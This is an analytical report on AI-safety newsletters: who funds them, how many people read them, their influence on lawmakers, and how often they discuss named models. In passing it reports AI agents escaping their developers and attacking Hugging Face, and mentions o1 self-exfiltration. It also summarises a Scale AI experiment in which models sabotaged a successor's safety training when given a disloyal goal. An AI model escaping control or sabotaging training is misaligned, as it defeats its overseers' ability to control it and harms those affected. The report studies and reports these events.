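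Mowshowitz also wrote in *AI #196*, at Thanksgiving, that he was thankful to have become "trusted to distribute remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in. This may refer to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker he has written about at length. His *AI #189* includes a notice of a prize from the same fund, worth $5 million to $20 million, for helping AI companies inspect each other. If he advises on grants in AI safety, he has some say over the budgets of groups he writes about. That would be a different kind of conflict from Hashim's, because the groups would have a reason to please him.

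### The charge that the warnings are bought

Critics make several accusations about this money and often treat them as one. One accusation concerns Anthropic. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, a technology investor, accuses Amodei, the company's chief executive, of "regulatory capture". On this account, Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would drive out start-ups and open-source models. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #170* that Sacks was among those who stopped a planned executive order on AI in May.

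Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, summarises a broader accusation that nearly everyone who warns about AI is running a paid influence campaign to promote left-wing or globalist agendas, entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, or otherwise mislead the public. Weiss-Blatt makes a more careful version of the same criticism in posts on who funds warnings of extinction. The White House has joined in by reposting a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

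Tyler Johnston, who writes for the Substack newsletter Model Republic, thinks the accusers are doing what they accuse others of. The backlash took off after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a thread of warnings about AI that drew 173 million views. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash, and sort their posts into nine lines of attack, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Use of all nine jumped right after the resignation. He found that the most active accounts included the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, and political groups with ties to the industry, such as Leading the Future.

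Johnston's evidence shows that people with a financial interest in light regulation were among the loudest critics, but it is much weaker on whether anyone coordinated them. The jump in September doesn't settle that, because a thread with 173 million views would have set off plenty of independent critics on the same day. He also can't say what share of all criticism of AI safety came from the industry, because he searched for the attacks and then looked at who was making them. He found heavy posting from commentators with no known industry ties too, and from some on the left who dismiss the fears as industry hype.

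The critics could be right about the newsletters even if Johnston is right about them. He accepts part of their charge, writing that many well-funded groups are trying to get their message about AI risk to the public and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. But he complains that the other side gets less scepticism. Mowshowitz announced in his *AI #188* that he would be "following the money" as well, and a week later dismissed the attacks as ad hominem.

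### What the funding records establish

The best-documented spending on both sides was on the 2026 midterm elections. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and some of the funders' names come from The New Republic.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | stricter regulation of AI | light federal regulation |
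| Funders include | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale |
| Midterm spending | over $63 million | at least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
| New York primary of Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Johnston's point about symmetry holds up well. AI money paid for both campaigns in similar amounts, and Bores lost although the side that wanted regulation spent nearly twice as much on his race. Sacks's theory also has some support, since Anthropic paid to elect people who want stricter rules. But a company that sincerely believed its product was dangerous would do the same, so the spending can't show Anthropic's real motive.

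Some people who worry about AI risk share Sacks's suspicion. In the MisAnthropic Statement, the Center for AI Safety and its co-signers accuse Anthropic of having "lobbied [lawmakers] for self-serving regulation". Sacks and the signers want opposite things, which makes it harder to dismiss either side as just repeating a political line.

The main evidence of who pays for newsletters comes from the writers' disclosures and one claim in *AISN #86*, not from this election money. In that issue, the Center's staff write that Anthropic's leadership built most of the organisations working on AI safety and is "roughly" their only funder. They think this discourages researchers from criticising the company, for fear of losing grants or jobs. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, so the staff expect its influence to grow now that the company is public.

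If accurate, this would be a serious criticism of the genre, and it comes from people within it. But the staff give no figures in that passage, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Either Anthropic's leaders also fund the Center, in which case their money didn't stop it from attacking them, or they don't, in which case they aren't the field's only funders. It is easier to believe the weaker claim that a few rich donors pay for much of the field and that people who depend on them may hold back.

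AI companies' money also reaches the genre through advertising. The podcast that interviewed Mowshowitz in August, Cognitive Revolution, had Claude as its sponsor.

Records show that people who already took AI risk seriously pay for a large part of this writing, and *Transformer* says so openly. They don't establish that the money changed what anyone wrote, and the order of events suggests that in some cases it didn't. Clark started *Import AI* in 2016, before Anthropic existed. Mowshowitz was blogging before he covered AI every week. Hashim had worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism before he started his newsletter.

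The writers also disagree with each other in public, sometimes harshly. The Center campaigns against the company that Clark co-founded. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz called the negative reactions to a Center paper "extremely deserved"; the paper proposed engineering AIs so that nobody could claim they deserve rights. People following a single script wouldn't behave like this. A critic could answer that they are arguing about details, and that all four accept the premise the donors care about, which is that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The critic would be right, and the disagreements don't weaken that point.

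Donors can shape a genre without changing any writer's mind, because they choose whom to support. Transformer has a staff of six, while Weiss-Blatt, on the sceptical side, publishes only occasionally. Some of that difference may come from how much each side has to say or how many people want to read it. Someone could estimate how much of it is due to donors by comparing what Transformer published before and after each grant, but they would need the dates and amounts, which Transformer doesn't give on its About page.

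## How many people read them, and who the readers are

Newsletters mainly about AI risk have roughly 10,000 to 35,000 email subscribers. Import AI has 70,000 or more, and the most popular general newsletters about AI have hundreds of thousands. Substack shows each writer an exact count, but outsiders see only the figures that writers choose to publish and directories collect, which often differ.

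### Subscriber figures

In late May 2026, the Center for AI Safety advertised over 23,000 subscribers on the sign-up page of its AI Safety Newsletter, almost nine times as many as the Alignment Newsletter had in March 2022. Clark says in *About*, the biography on his website, that 70,000 people read Import AI each week. In April 2026, when Transformer was advertising for a head of audience, Hashim wrote that it had over 11,000 subscribers and wanted more than 20,000 by the end of the year.

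Mowshowitz gives no number on his About page. YesPress' *Zvi Mowshowitz*, a flattering profile without sources, credits him with more than 33,000 subscribers.

Gary Marcus claims over 123,000 subscribers for *Marcus on AI*, one of the better-known newsletters. Marcus is a cognitive scientist who doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence but still wants governments to regulate them. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, formerly *AI Snake Oil*, has more than 78,000 free subscribers, according to its entry in Sidestack, a directory of Substack newsletters. The entry also has figures for the newsletters they recommend, including *One Useful Thing*, in which the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick writes about AI at work and in education, and Timothy B. Lee's *Understanding AI*.

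| Newsletter | Subscribers | Date of the figure | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Newsletter | over 23,000 | May 2026 | the Center, on its sign-up page |
| Import AI | 70,000 readers a week | February 2026 | Clark |
| Import AI | over 114,000 | 2026 | Frontier Voices (see below) |
| Transformer | over 11,000 | April 2026 | Transformer |
| Transformer | over 13,000 | December 2025 or later | AIWI (see below) |
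| Don't Worry About the Vase | over 33,000 | about April 2026 | YesPress |
| Marcus on AI | over 123,000 | November 2025 or November 2026 | Marcus |
| AI as Normal Technology | over 78,000 | June 2026 | Sidestack |
| Understanding AI | over 270,000 | June 2026 | Sidestack |
| One Useful Thing | over 450,000 | June 2026 | Sidestack |

The two subscriber figures for Transformer seem to be in the wrong order. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, gave the 13,000 figure in a note about a Transformer article that quoted AIWI's founder, Karl Koch. The number is followed by the date 2 December 2025 in brackets. Hashim described the list as growing fast, so it is unlikely to have shrunk to 11,000 by April. But the date may be when the article came out. If AIWI's staff wrote the note several months later and used the count they saw that day, both figures are right. The note doesn't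 show when they took the count, and Hashim's number is safer because he could see the real one.

The gap is much larger for Import AI. Clark's own figure is 70,000, while Frontier Voices' *Jack Clark*, a profile that an AI wrote from an archive of his statements, gives over 114,000 subscribers and cites nothing. The lack of a source would normally be a reason to ignore the higher figure, but Clark's could be out of date, because writers don't always keep their biographies up to date. Narayanan and Kapoor's *About us* still gave "over 60,000" readers in June 2026, when Sidestack had them at 78,000. Clark's 70,000 could also be the number of people who read each issue, out of a list of 114,000, though that would mean about 61 percent of the list reads it every week. An undated copy of the newsletter's Substack description on Upcarta has "tens of thousands of readers", which should mean fewer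 than 100,000, but it may go back to 2023.

The figure for Mowshowitz is probably about right. YesPress' *Ethan Mollick* lists more than 429,000 subscribers for One Useful Thing, within 5 percent of Sidestack's number, so these profiles seem to contain real counts at least some of the time.

Directories also go out of date. Sidestack's page for *One Useful Thing* shows 300,000 free subscribers, which omits a third of Mollick's list. The page must be old, because it gives Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter its former name, with 57,000 subscribers. Marcus's figure is identical in copies of his sign-up page dated a year apart, so either his list stopped growing or one of the dates is wrong.

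Despite these uncertainties, sceptical writers clearly have plenty of readers. Marcus alone has more subscribers than the Center, Transformer and Mowshowitz combined (about 67,000), and Narayanan and Kapoor probably do too. So low demand can't be the whole reason Transformer publishes so much more than Weiss-Blatt. The comparison is imperfect, because Marcus and the Princeton pair mostly criticise what AI companies claim for their products, while Weiss-Blatt criticises the people who warn about extinction.

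### What a subscriber count leaves out

The writers above don't give open rates with their subscriber counts, so the nearest evidence is from other fields. Free Press, an American group that campaigns on media policy, reported open rates "at times reaching 70 percent" for its new newsletter and called this far above industry standards. Its staff concluded that seven in ten subscribers open and read every issue, which overstates the figure because 70 percent was a peak and opening an email isn't the same as reading it. Some email programs also load images automatically, which the sender's software can record as an opening even if nobody looked.

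If the AI Safety Newsletter matched Free Press's best open rates, about 16,000 people would open an issue. With an illustrative open rate of 40 percent, about 9,000 would.

Subscriber counts can also include dead addresses, especially on old lists. A subscriber who changes jobs may abandon a work address, and the writer will keep counting it until emails bounce. Clark has been collecting addresses since 2016, and many of his readers work in research or policy, where people change jobs often. His list has had more time than the others to accumulate dead addresses, though he may have removed some of them.

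Paying subscribers are much less likely than free ones to be abandoned email addresses. Reletter's *Don't Worry About the Vase* lists "Hundreds of paid subscribers" for Mowshowitz, and Reletter's *Marcus on AI* lists thousands for Marcus. Mowshowitz's paying subscribers are at most about 3 percent of his 33,000, but they pay for a newsletter they would get anyway. Their number is a minimum estimate of his committed readership, and the real number must be far higher.

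The count also misses people who read without subscribing, who may outnumber subscribers for some writers. Goedecke's software blog is an extreme example. In *2025 was an excellent year for this blog*, he reported just over 2,500 email subscribers and 700,000 page views in December, or about 280 views per subscriber. His ratio isn't a reliable guide to AI newsletters, because he had only offered email since May and one person can account for many views. But his figures show that a widely read site can have a small email list.

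Mowshowitz is the most likely of the four leading writers to have many readers who aren't counted as subscribers, because his posts also run on WordPress and LessWrong and he tells people to subscribe only if they want email. Transformer opens its weekly email with a link for people who received it from someone else. One subscriber in a congressional office could forward it to everyone there who works on technology, and the subscriber list would still include only one address.

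### How many different people

Adding up the lists counts some people more than once. Import AI, the Center's newsletter and Transformer have 70,000, 23,000 and 11,000 addresses, which is 104,000 in total. If nobody subscribes to more than one of them, they reach 104,000 different addresses. If everyone on the two smaller lists also gets Import AI, they reach only 70,000. The true number is somewhere in between, and it depends on the overlaps:

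different addresses = sum of the three lists − addresses on each pair of lists + addresses on all three

The last term adds back people on all three lists, who are counted three times in the sum and then subtracted three times, once for each pair of lists.

Suppose, with invented overlaps, that half of the Center's subscribers (11,500) and half of Transformer's (5,500) also get Import AI, 2,000 people get both the Center's newsletter and Transformer, and 1,000 of those get all three. The three newsletters would then have 104,000 − 11,500 − 5,500 − 2,000 + 1,000 = 86,000 different subscribers.

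Adding Mowshowitz's 33,000 subscribers raises the maximum to 137,000 but leaves the minimum at 70,000, since all of them could also subscribe to Clark's Import AI. The uncertainty about the size of Clark's list matters more. If he has 114,000 subscribers, the original three lists reach between 114,000 and 148,000 addresses, entirely above the earlier range of 70,000 to 104,000. Knowing the true size of his list would therefore be more useful than knowing how much the lists overlap.

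The newsletters' readerships probably overlap a lot, because people who want one newsletter about AI risk often want another. Substack's recommendations add to the overlap. Mollick has recommended Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, and they recommend him. The Center's four recommendations, however, don't include Import AI, Transformer or Mowshowitz. Someone might also get one newsletter at a work address and another at a home address, so addresses don't correspond exactly to people.

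### Likes

Substack also shows the number of likes on each post. Likes are a weak measure of readership, because most readers never leave one and some who do aren't subscribers. But they are public and not self-reported.

Issues 75 to 86 of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter got between 16 and 56 likes each, averaging about 35. The highest count is under 0.3 percent of the newsletter's mailing list. This table compares the newsletter with others, using the list sizes above and, for Import AI, Clark's own figure of 70,000.

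| Newsletter | Posts | Likes per post | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | two posts, spring 2026 | 25 and 45 | 0.2% and 0.4% |
| One Useful Thing | five posts, July to October 2026 | 787 to 1,392 | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| AI Safety Newsletter | 12 issues, June to November 2026 | 16 to 56 | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| Marcus on AI | one post, mid-2026 | 185 | 0.2% |
| Import AI | four issues, August to September 2025 | 19 to 27 | under 0.04% |

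Four of the five newsletters get one like for every 250 to 1,500 subscribers. The exception, Import AI, gets fewer likes than the Center's newsletter despite having three times as many subscribers. The like counts for One Useful Thing are from Mollick's *One Useful Thing*, and those for Transformer are from Reletter's *Transformer*.

The low number on Import AI's archive page could mean that many of Clark's addresses are dead, or that his subscribers read the long research summaries in their inbox and have no reason to open the website. His sample is also a year older than the others. If his list really has 114,000 addresses, the share is even lower. This doesn't show that Import AI has fewer readers than the Center's newsletter, but it is a reason to doubt that 70,000 people read it every week.

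Likes are more useful for comparing issues of the same newsletter. Only four of the Center's 12 issues got more than 40 likes, all consecutive, from 4 August to 15 September. They covered AI agents that escaped from OpenAI and Anthropic, the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face, and Coxon's resignation. The issue with the fewest likes was about the midterm elections. Readers seem to have responded most to incidents with real models. However, the number of subscribers may also have changed over the summer, and the November issues had less time to collect likes.

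### Who the readers are

Most descriptions of these readers come from the writers, who have an interest in making their audience sound important. Narayanan and Kapoor list researchers, policy makers, journalists and AI enthusiasts, but don't say how many of each. Transformer promises information to "decision makers" on its About page, which describes the readers its staff want. In the job notice, Hashim reported particular growth in Washington but gave no figure.

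Transformer also gains some of its subscribers through advertising. Its job notice asked for someone to manage its LinkedIn campaigns, and the job has since gone to Oliver Kemp, formerly audience editor at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. LinkedIn lets advertisers target people by employer and job title, so the campaigns could well reach policy staff. Subscribers who arrive through an advertisement may be less interested than people who looked for the newsletter themselves, which is another reason to be careful when comparing lists of different sizes.

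Avoq, a Washington lobbying and communications firm that surveys people who work in policy, considers LinkedIn a sensible choice. In its 2026 survey, LinkedIn was one of the few platforms that Democrats, Republicans and supporters of Trump's MAGA movement all used. Republicans read newsletters much more than other news sources. Democrats preferred news sites but were more likely to follow opinion writers through newsletters and articles. MAGA respondents favoured X and search engines.

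The survey suggests that email is a good way to reach policy staff of both parties, but perhaps for different purposes. If Republicans mainly want news and Democrats will also take opinion, a briefing like Transformer's should appeal to both parties more than a long argument by Mowshowitz. That is a guess, because the findings Avoq announced don't cover AI newsletters. Avoq also gave neither the sample size nor percentages for these differences, and it sells advice on how to reach the people it surveys.

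Evidence on where readers live is worse. InboxReads, another directory, ranks the countries where people have viewed Import AI as the United States, Belgium, Singapore, Hong Kong and Canada, but doesn't explain where its data comes from. A ranking that puts Belgium ahead of Britain for an English-language newsletter more likely reflects a handful of visits than readership among EU officials in Brussels.

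### Readers in China

The best research on a distant audience for this kind of writing covers essays, not newsletters. For *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 61 sources from mainland China that discussed four long Western texts. These were "AI 2027", an earlier scenario by the group behind "AI 2040"; "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner; and "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang.

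Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. The fellow estimated that Amodei's essay and "AI 2027" each had over a million readers in total, and that the other two had hundreds of thousands. Threads about Amodei's essay on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had nearly 280,000 views, four times the weekly readership that Clark claims for Import AI. One person can account for several views, and the fellow doesn't explain how they estimated readers from views, but the essays clearly reached far beyond subscribers to English-language newsletters.

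Chinese readers mostly saw the essays in versions by intermediaries such as AI Era and Synced, two accounts on the messaging app WeChat with millions of followers each. These accounts summarise foreign work for people who follow AI, much as Clark does in English. Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four essays. For Amodei's essay, the figure was 18 percent. The financial news provider Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation but left out the paragraph that describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The fellow thinks this was probably self-censorship, because the originals are freely available in China.

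The fellow calls the coverage serious and sympathetic, but the main statistic, that 85 percent of the sources took no position on the essays, doesn't quite support this. A reporter who summarises a warning without comment may agree with it or may be short of time. The sample includes only outlets that covered the essays, so it also can't show how many Chinese outlets ignored them.

The publisher's interest in one of the essays doesn't seem to have biased the count. The Center for AI Safety publishes AI Frontiers, and Hendrycks, who runs the Center, is an author of that essay. But his essay did worst, with six articles against more than 20 for Amodei's.

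The evidence that these readers lead to influence is weaker still. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation, has researched how academics, journalists and company researchers absorb international debates and pass them on to regulators. The fellow cites this research to argue that Chinese tech commentators "may have significant influence" on policymakers and AI companies. None of the 61 sources provides evidence that an official acted differently after reading about these essays. Newsletters could spread in China by the same route, but the article gives no example.

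### Influence on lawmakers

Newsletter writers want to influence policy, and in 2026 American politicians began to pay much more attention to AI risk. Mowshowitz described this change in October without crediting newsletters, though as a newsletter writer he had reason to. By his account, Representative Greg Casar became convinced of the existential risk after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Casar and others were then ready to react when Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face became news.

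Soares told the magazine Intelligencer, in remarks Mowshowitz quotes, that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but that a meeting he later planned with one representative grew until about six members had come with questions. Coxon's thread drew more than a thousand views for every address on the three mailing lists. The pollster David Shor reported that voters' interest in AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

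Mowshowitz also covered a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents. He hadn't watched it and relied on a long X post by someone who had. According to that post, the senators knew the details of the Hugging Face attack and understood terms such as "misalignment" and "recursive self-improvement". Their staff could have learned these terms from a newsletter, but also from the news, AI companies, lobbyists or the witnesses, who included the president of METR and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of "AI 2027". Kokotajlo's group publishes a newsletter, but senators invited him to testify in person.

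Newsletters have plausibly influenced people in ways that are very hard to document, so the effect is hard to prove or refute. People who remember the book that changed their mind often forget the weekly email that told them what a jailbreak was. A staffer who writes a briefing from three newsletters has no reason to cite them, and the member of Congress who reads it may never know they were used.

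The documented contacts between lawmakers and newsletter writers don't show that the lawmakers read the newsletters. Casar gave Transformer an interview about his bill, which shows that he wanted to reach its readers. Marcus recalled in 2026 that Senator John Kennedy had asked him at a 2023 Senate hearing for his most important suggestions for AI laws. Marcus's first suggestion was checks before release, similar to the US government's review of new drugs. He was there as an expert witness, and could have given the same answer if he had never written a newsletter.

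The influence of *Import AI* on officials is the hardest to measure, because Clark has many other ways to reach them. He sat on the US government's National AI Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024, has taken part in working groups for organisations including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and now runs policy at Anthropic. An official who follows his advice may have read it in the newsletter or heard it in a meeting.

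The clearest documented effect of Jack Clark's *Import AI* is on journalists. One article links to his website and quotes him as the expert who "first flagged the paper in his weekly AI research newsletter". He was still policy director at OpenAI then, before ChatGPT's release, and the newsletter probably had far fewer subscribers than it does now.

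## How often they discuss named models rather than hypothetical systems

Newsletter titles rarely name an AI model. Of the 67 titles in the count below, nine name a model that exists, seven are about a hypothetical system, and 27 are about laws, money or people. The articles name models more often. Ten of 16 mention at least one, and only two are mainly about AI that nobody has built. These are this report's own counts from small samples, and no second reader has checked the coding.

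### The counting rule

The rule sorts titles into five classes. The examples in the table come from the archive page of the Center for AI Safety (2026), except the fourth, which is the title the Center gave an issue in June 2023.

| Class | What belongs in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Named model | an existing model, chatbot or AI agent, by name | "Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it" |
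| Existing system, not named | particular systems that exist, known only by their maker or by an event | "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic" |
| AI in general | AI or language models as a whole, or a benchmark | "AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks on Critical Infrastructure" |
| Hypothetical system | AI that nobody has built | "Statement on Extinction Risks, Competitive Pressures, and When Will AI Reach Human-Level?" |
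| No system | laws, money, people | "Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord" |

Many titles list several topics and fit more than one class. Each goes into the first class that applies, in this order: named model, hypothetical system, existing system without a name, AI in general, no system. The two classes that matter most here come first, so a title that fits either one is counted there even if it also lists bills. A title that mentions AI only as the subject of a law, a lawsuit or a diplomatic meeting, such as "The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI", counts as having no system.

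Names of chatbots and agents count as model names because readers know which system the writer means, but names of companies and websites don't count. The title of issue 68 of the AI Safety Newsletter, "Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior", therefore doesn't count as naming a model, because Moltbook is a social network for AI agents and the title doesn't name any of the agents.

Some titles are hard to classify under any rule. One from September 2023 begins "Google DeepMind's GPT-4 Competitor". It counts as naming a model here because it mentions GPT-4, but someone classifying titles by subject would disagree, since the competitor was Gemini, which Google hadn't released yet. Issue 74 has "AI Betrayal Could Deter Reckless AI Use" in its title. An AI that betrays the army using it is only a possibility so far, so the title counts as hypothetical, but a reader could take "AI" to mean today's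 systems. With so few titles in each class, two or three decisions like these can change the percentages noticeably.

### What the titles are about

The Center for AI Safety's *Sitemap* (2026) lists the titles of issues 68 to 85, and the archive page gives the title of issue 86. Only two of these 19 titles name a model. Issue 75 names Claude Fable 5, and issue 76 names Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Four more, such as "New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta", refer to existing systems without naming them.

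The archive page also shows subtitles for issues 75 to 86, and counting those would change the category of three issues. Issue 81 would count as discussing a named model because its subtitle mentions GPT-6 Astra. Issue 77 would count as discussing a hypothetical system because its subtitle mentions the scenario "AI 2040". Issue 82 would move from no system to AI in general because its subtitle mentions a benchmark.

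The Center for AI Safety's website lists 24 of its newsletter's 28 issues from 2023 by number only. The staff also posted the newsletter on the EA Forum under full titles, but issues 10, 11, 15 and 19 are missing from the list there. Issue 1 has no subject in its title, which leaves 23 issues whose titles give a subject.

Transformer's early weekly issues had only dates as titles, with the topics underneath, so its rows in the table count title and subtitle together. One list from Transformer has six weekly issues from July to early September 2024, and a later one has 12 from October 2024 to mid-January 2025. Leaving out an issue described only as "A holiday roundup" gives 17. Transformer's home page of March 2026 has five more. Both periods have gaps.

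| Titles | Number | Named model | Existing, not named | AI in general | Hypothetical | No system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Newsletter, 2023 | 23 | 3 (13%) | 2 (9%) | 8 (35%) | 3 (13%) | 7 (30%) |
| AI Safety Newsletter, 2026 | 19 | 2 (11%) | 4 (21%) | 4 (21%) | 1 (5%) | 8 (42%) |
| Transformer Weekly, July 2024 to January 2025 | 17 | 4 (24%) | 2 (12%) | 1 (6%) | 1 (6%) | 9 (53%) |
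| Transformer Weekly, February to March 2026 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Import AI 458, 481 and 482 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The Center named models in its titles about as rarely in 2026 as in 2023. Both of the 2026 titles were about a leading model itself, but none of the three 2023 titles was. One named ChatGPT and another GPT-4, in each case only because another company was building a competitor. The third named ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody had set up and told to destroy humanity.

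Titles about unnamed existing systems rose from two to four, and those about hypothetical systems fell from three to one. Differences of two titles could easily be chance. The comparison is also uneven, because the 2023 titles list up to five topics and the 2026 ones only one or two, so a model had more chances to be mentioned in 2023. Counting only the first topic in each title leaves two of 23, ChaosGPT and the GPT-4 competitor.

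Transformer has the highest share of named models, probably because of its format. Hashim used to put three short topics under each date, and one was sometimes a model, such as "o1 self-exfiltration" (o1 was an OpenAI model) or "GPT-4o system card". Most of the other topics were bills, appointments or fundraising, as you'd expect from a newsletter for people who work on policy.

None of the three Import AI titles names a model, although Clark often writes about models. His titles name the subject of the research, as in "Huawei kernel benchmarks", and he names the models in the text. Three titles are too few for a meaningful percentage.

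Mowshowitz has no row in the table because the count doesn't include a continuous run of his titles. The titles of his weekly updates have a number and often a joke, such as "Everything, Everywhere, All At Once", so readers can't tell from them which models he discusses. His posts about a single model or event often name the model in the title, as in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, published on 13 June 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026). A count of his titles would depend on which posts it included, because very few weekly titles name a model and nearly all release-post titles do.

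### Counting the articles

Titles also omit some models that writers discuss in the text. Transformer's weekly issue *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* (July 2026) has no system in its main title, but the staff assess two new models in it, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

The second count therefore covers every headed piece in issues from two fortnights, 1 to 16 November 2023 and 9 to 23 June 2026. It includes one issue of the AI Safety Newsletter from each fortnight and two June 2026 issues of Transformer, which wasn't open to the public in 2023. It excludes Mowshowitz's posts from both fortnights. For Import AI, it uses two issues from November 2026 instead of issues from those fortnights, counting all five pieces in issue 482, including the short story, and the three pieces named in the title of issue 481.

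We record whether each piece names any model and which of the five classes its main subject falls into. The two are separate because a writer can mention a model without writing about it.

| Issues | Pieces | Name a model | Mainly about a named model | Mainly about a hypothetical system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Newsletter, 15 November 2023 | 3 | 1 (33%) | 1 (33%) | 0 |
| AI Safety Newsletter, 17 June 2026 | 2 | 2 (100%) | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) |
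| Transformer, 12 and 19 June 2026 | 3 | 2 (67%) | 2 (67%) | 0 |
| Import AI, November 2026 | 8 | 5 (63%) | 0 | 1 (13%) |

The percentages are only for comparison. When a row has two or three pieces, classifying one of them differently changes a share by 50 or 33 points.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 issue *National Institutions for AI Safety* names models in only one of its three pieces. That piece covers new releases and names ten models besides ChatGPT, including Grok-1, GPT-4 Turbo and Yi-34B, which comes from a Chinese start-up. The other two pieces are about governments. One covers the new AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and Singapore, and the other covers the summit at which 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk.

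Both pieces in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* (June 2026) mention Fable. The first covers its release and the government's order to restrict it. The second covers a proposal to slow down AI development, and is mainly about AIs that could build their successors without human help.

Two consecutive lead articles in Transformer were about Fable. *A Fable about the future of power* covers Anthropic's decision to stop outsiders from using the model to develop frontier AI. A week later, Hashim argued in *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* that the government's intervention might push officials into writing clear rules. The third piece, by Irwin, is about a senator who might trade child-safety laws for limits on state AI laws, and it names no model.

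*Import AI* is the exception, because five of the eight pieces name models but none is mainly about one. Of the eight, five are about benchmarks, tests or datasets, two are about start-ups, and one is fiction. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 appear in the lead piece of Clark's *Import AI 482* because Chinese researchers used them to test software for Huawei's chips. Another piece covers a test of whether AI agents notice that their scientific simulator is wrong. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at default settings when the simulator left out real physics. Clark usually mentions models as examples, so the newsletter's share of pieces on named models depends on whether one counts mentions or main subjects.

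The short news entries at the end of an issue show a similar pattern with larger numbers. In the Center's 2023 issue, one of the 19 entries names a model, Google's Bard (5 percent). In the June 2026 issue, two of the 12 do (17 percent), and both name Claude Mythos. Nearly all the other entries in both years are about politics, money, research in general or opinions.

### When a real model is evidence about a future one

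Writers often move from real AI to imagined AI within one piece, as in the Center's item on GPT-5.6, but each piece has to be classified as one or the other. The second piece in the Center's June issue also does this. It summarises an Anthropic post on how much of the company's own research Claude now does. It covers Claude's improvement at programming, then Anthropic's three possible futures, which involve models that don't exist: progress could level off, AI could speed up research under human oversight, or AI could take over its own development completely. The Center's staff then return to Fable and its restrictions on helping with AI development. The piece counts as hypothetical because its conclusions are about the third future, though most of its evidence is about Claude.

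The first piece, which counts as discussing a named model, moves in the opposite direction. After explaining the order against Fable, the staff suggest that a government willing to issue it might also ban companies from fully automating AI development, and a reader could come away thinking mainly about that possibility.

Clark's lecture in *Import AI 458* (Clark) follows the same pattern at much greater length. He starts with a graph of scores by existing models and lists real results, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and the flaws that Claude Mythos found in software. He says colleagues at Anthropic stopped writing code themselves once they had Opus 4.6. Then he extends the graph and predicts that AI will be able to design its own successors in December 2028. Elsewhere in the lecture he predicts this "within the next two years", which would be earlier.

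The 2028 date depends on the trend continuing, as Clark openly says. He argues that companies have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to the next round of computing. These commitments are a reason to expect some progress, but they don't show that it will include machines that design their successors.

In issue 481 he covers a more direct link, an experiment by the data company Scale AI. Its researchers gave six existing models, including Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, ordinary jobs in training a successor model, along with a hidden task that a disloyal AI might carry out, such as weakening the successor's safety training. The models completed the hidden task in 180 of 374 runs, or 48 percent. Because the researchers assigned the disloyal goal, the result shows what these models can do when given one and leaves open whether any future model will develop such a goal on its own.

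Some subjects also move from the hypothetical class to the existing one because predicted events happen. In May 2023 the Center used "Rogue AIs" in a title to describe a possibility. In August 2026 its title "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic" reported news. In the 12 June article, Transformer's staff made the same point about companies that keep their best models to themselves, which people had predicted for years before "it stopped being a theory". A writer with the same worries in both years would have changed class, so a rising share of discussion about real models doesn't show that newsletter writers have lost interest in hypothetical ones.

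### Releases, reports and incidents

Writers can report on models only if companies or testers publish something about them. They usually publish much more now than in 2023. When xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023, the Center's staff could compare its test scores with those of GPT-3.5, but they noted that xAI hadn't released information about dangerous capabilities or misuse. They also noted that OpenAI hadn't explained how it would prevent customers from removing GPT-4's safeguards by further training, and they had little more to write about either risk.

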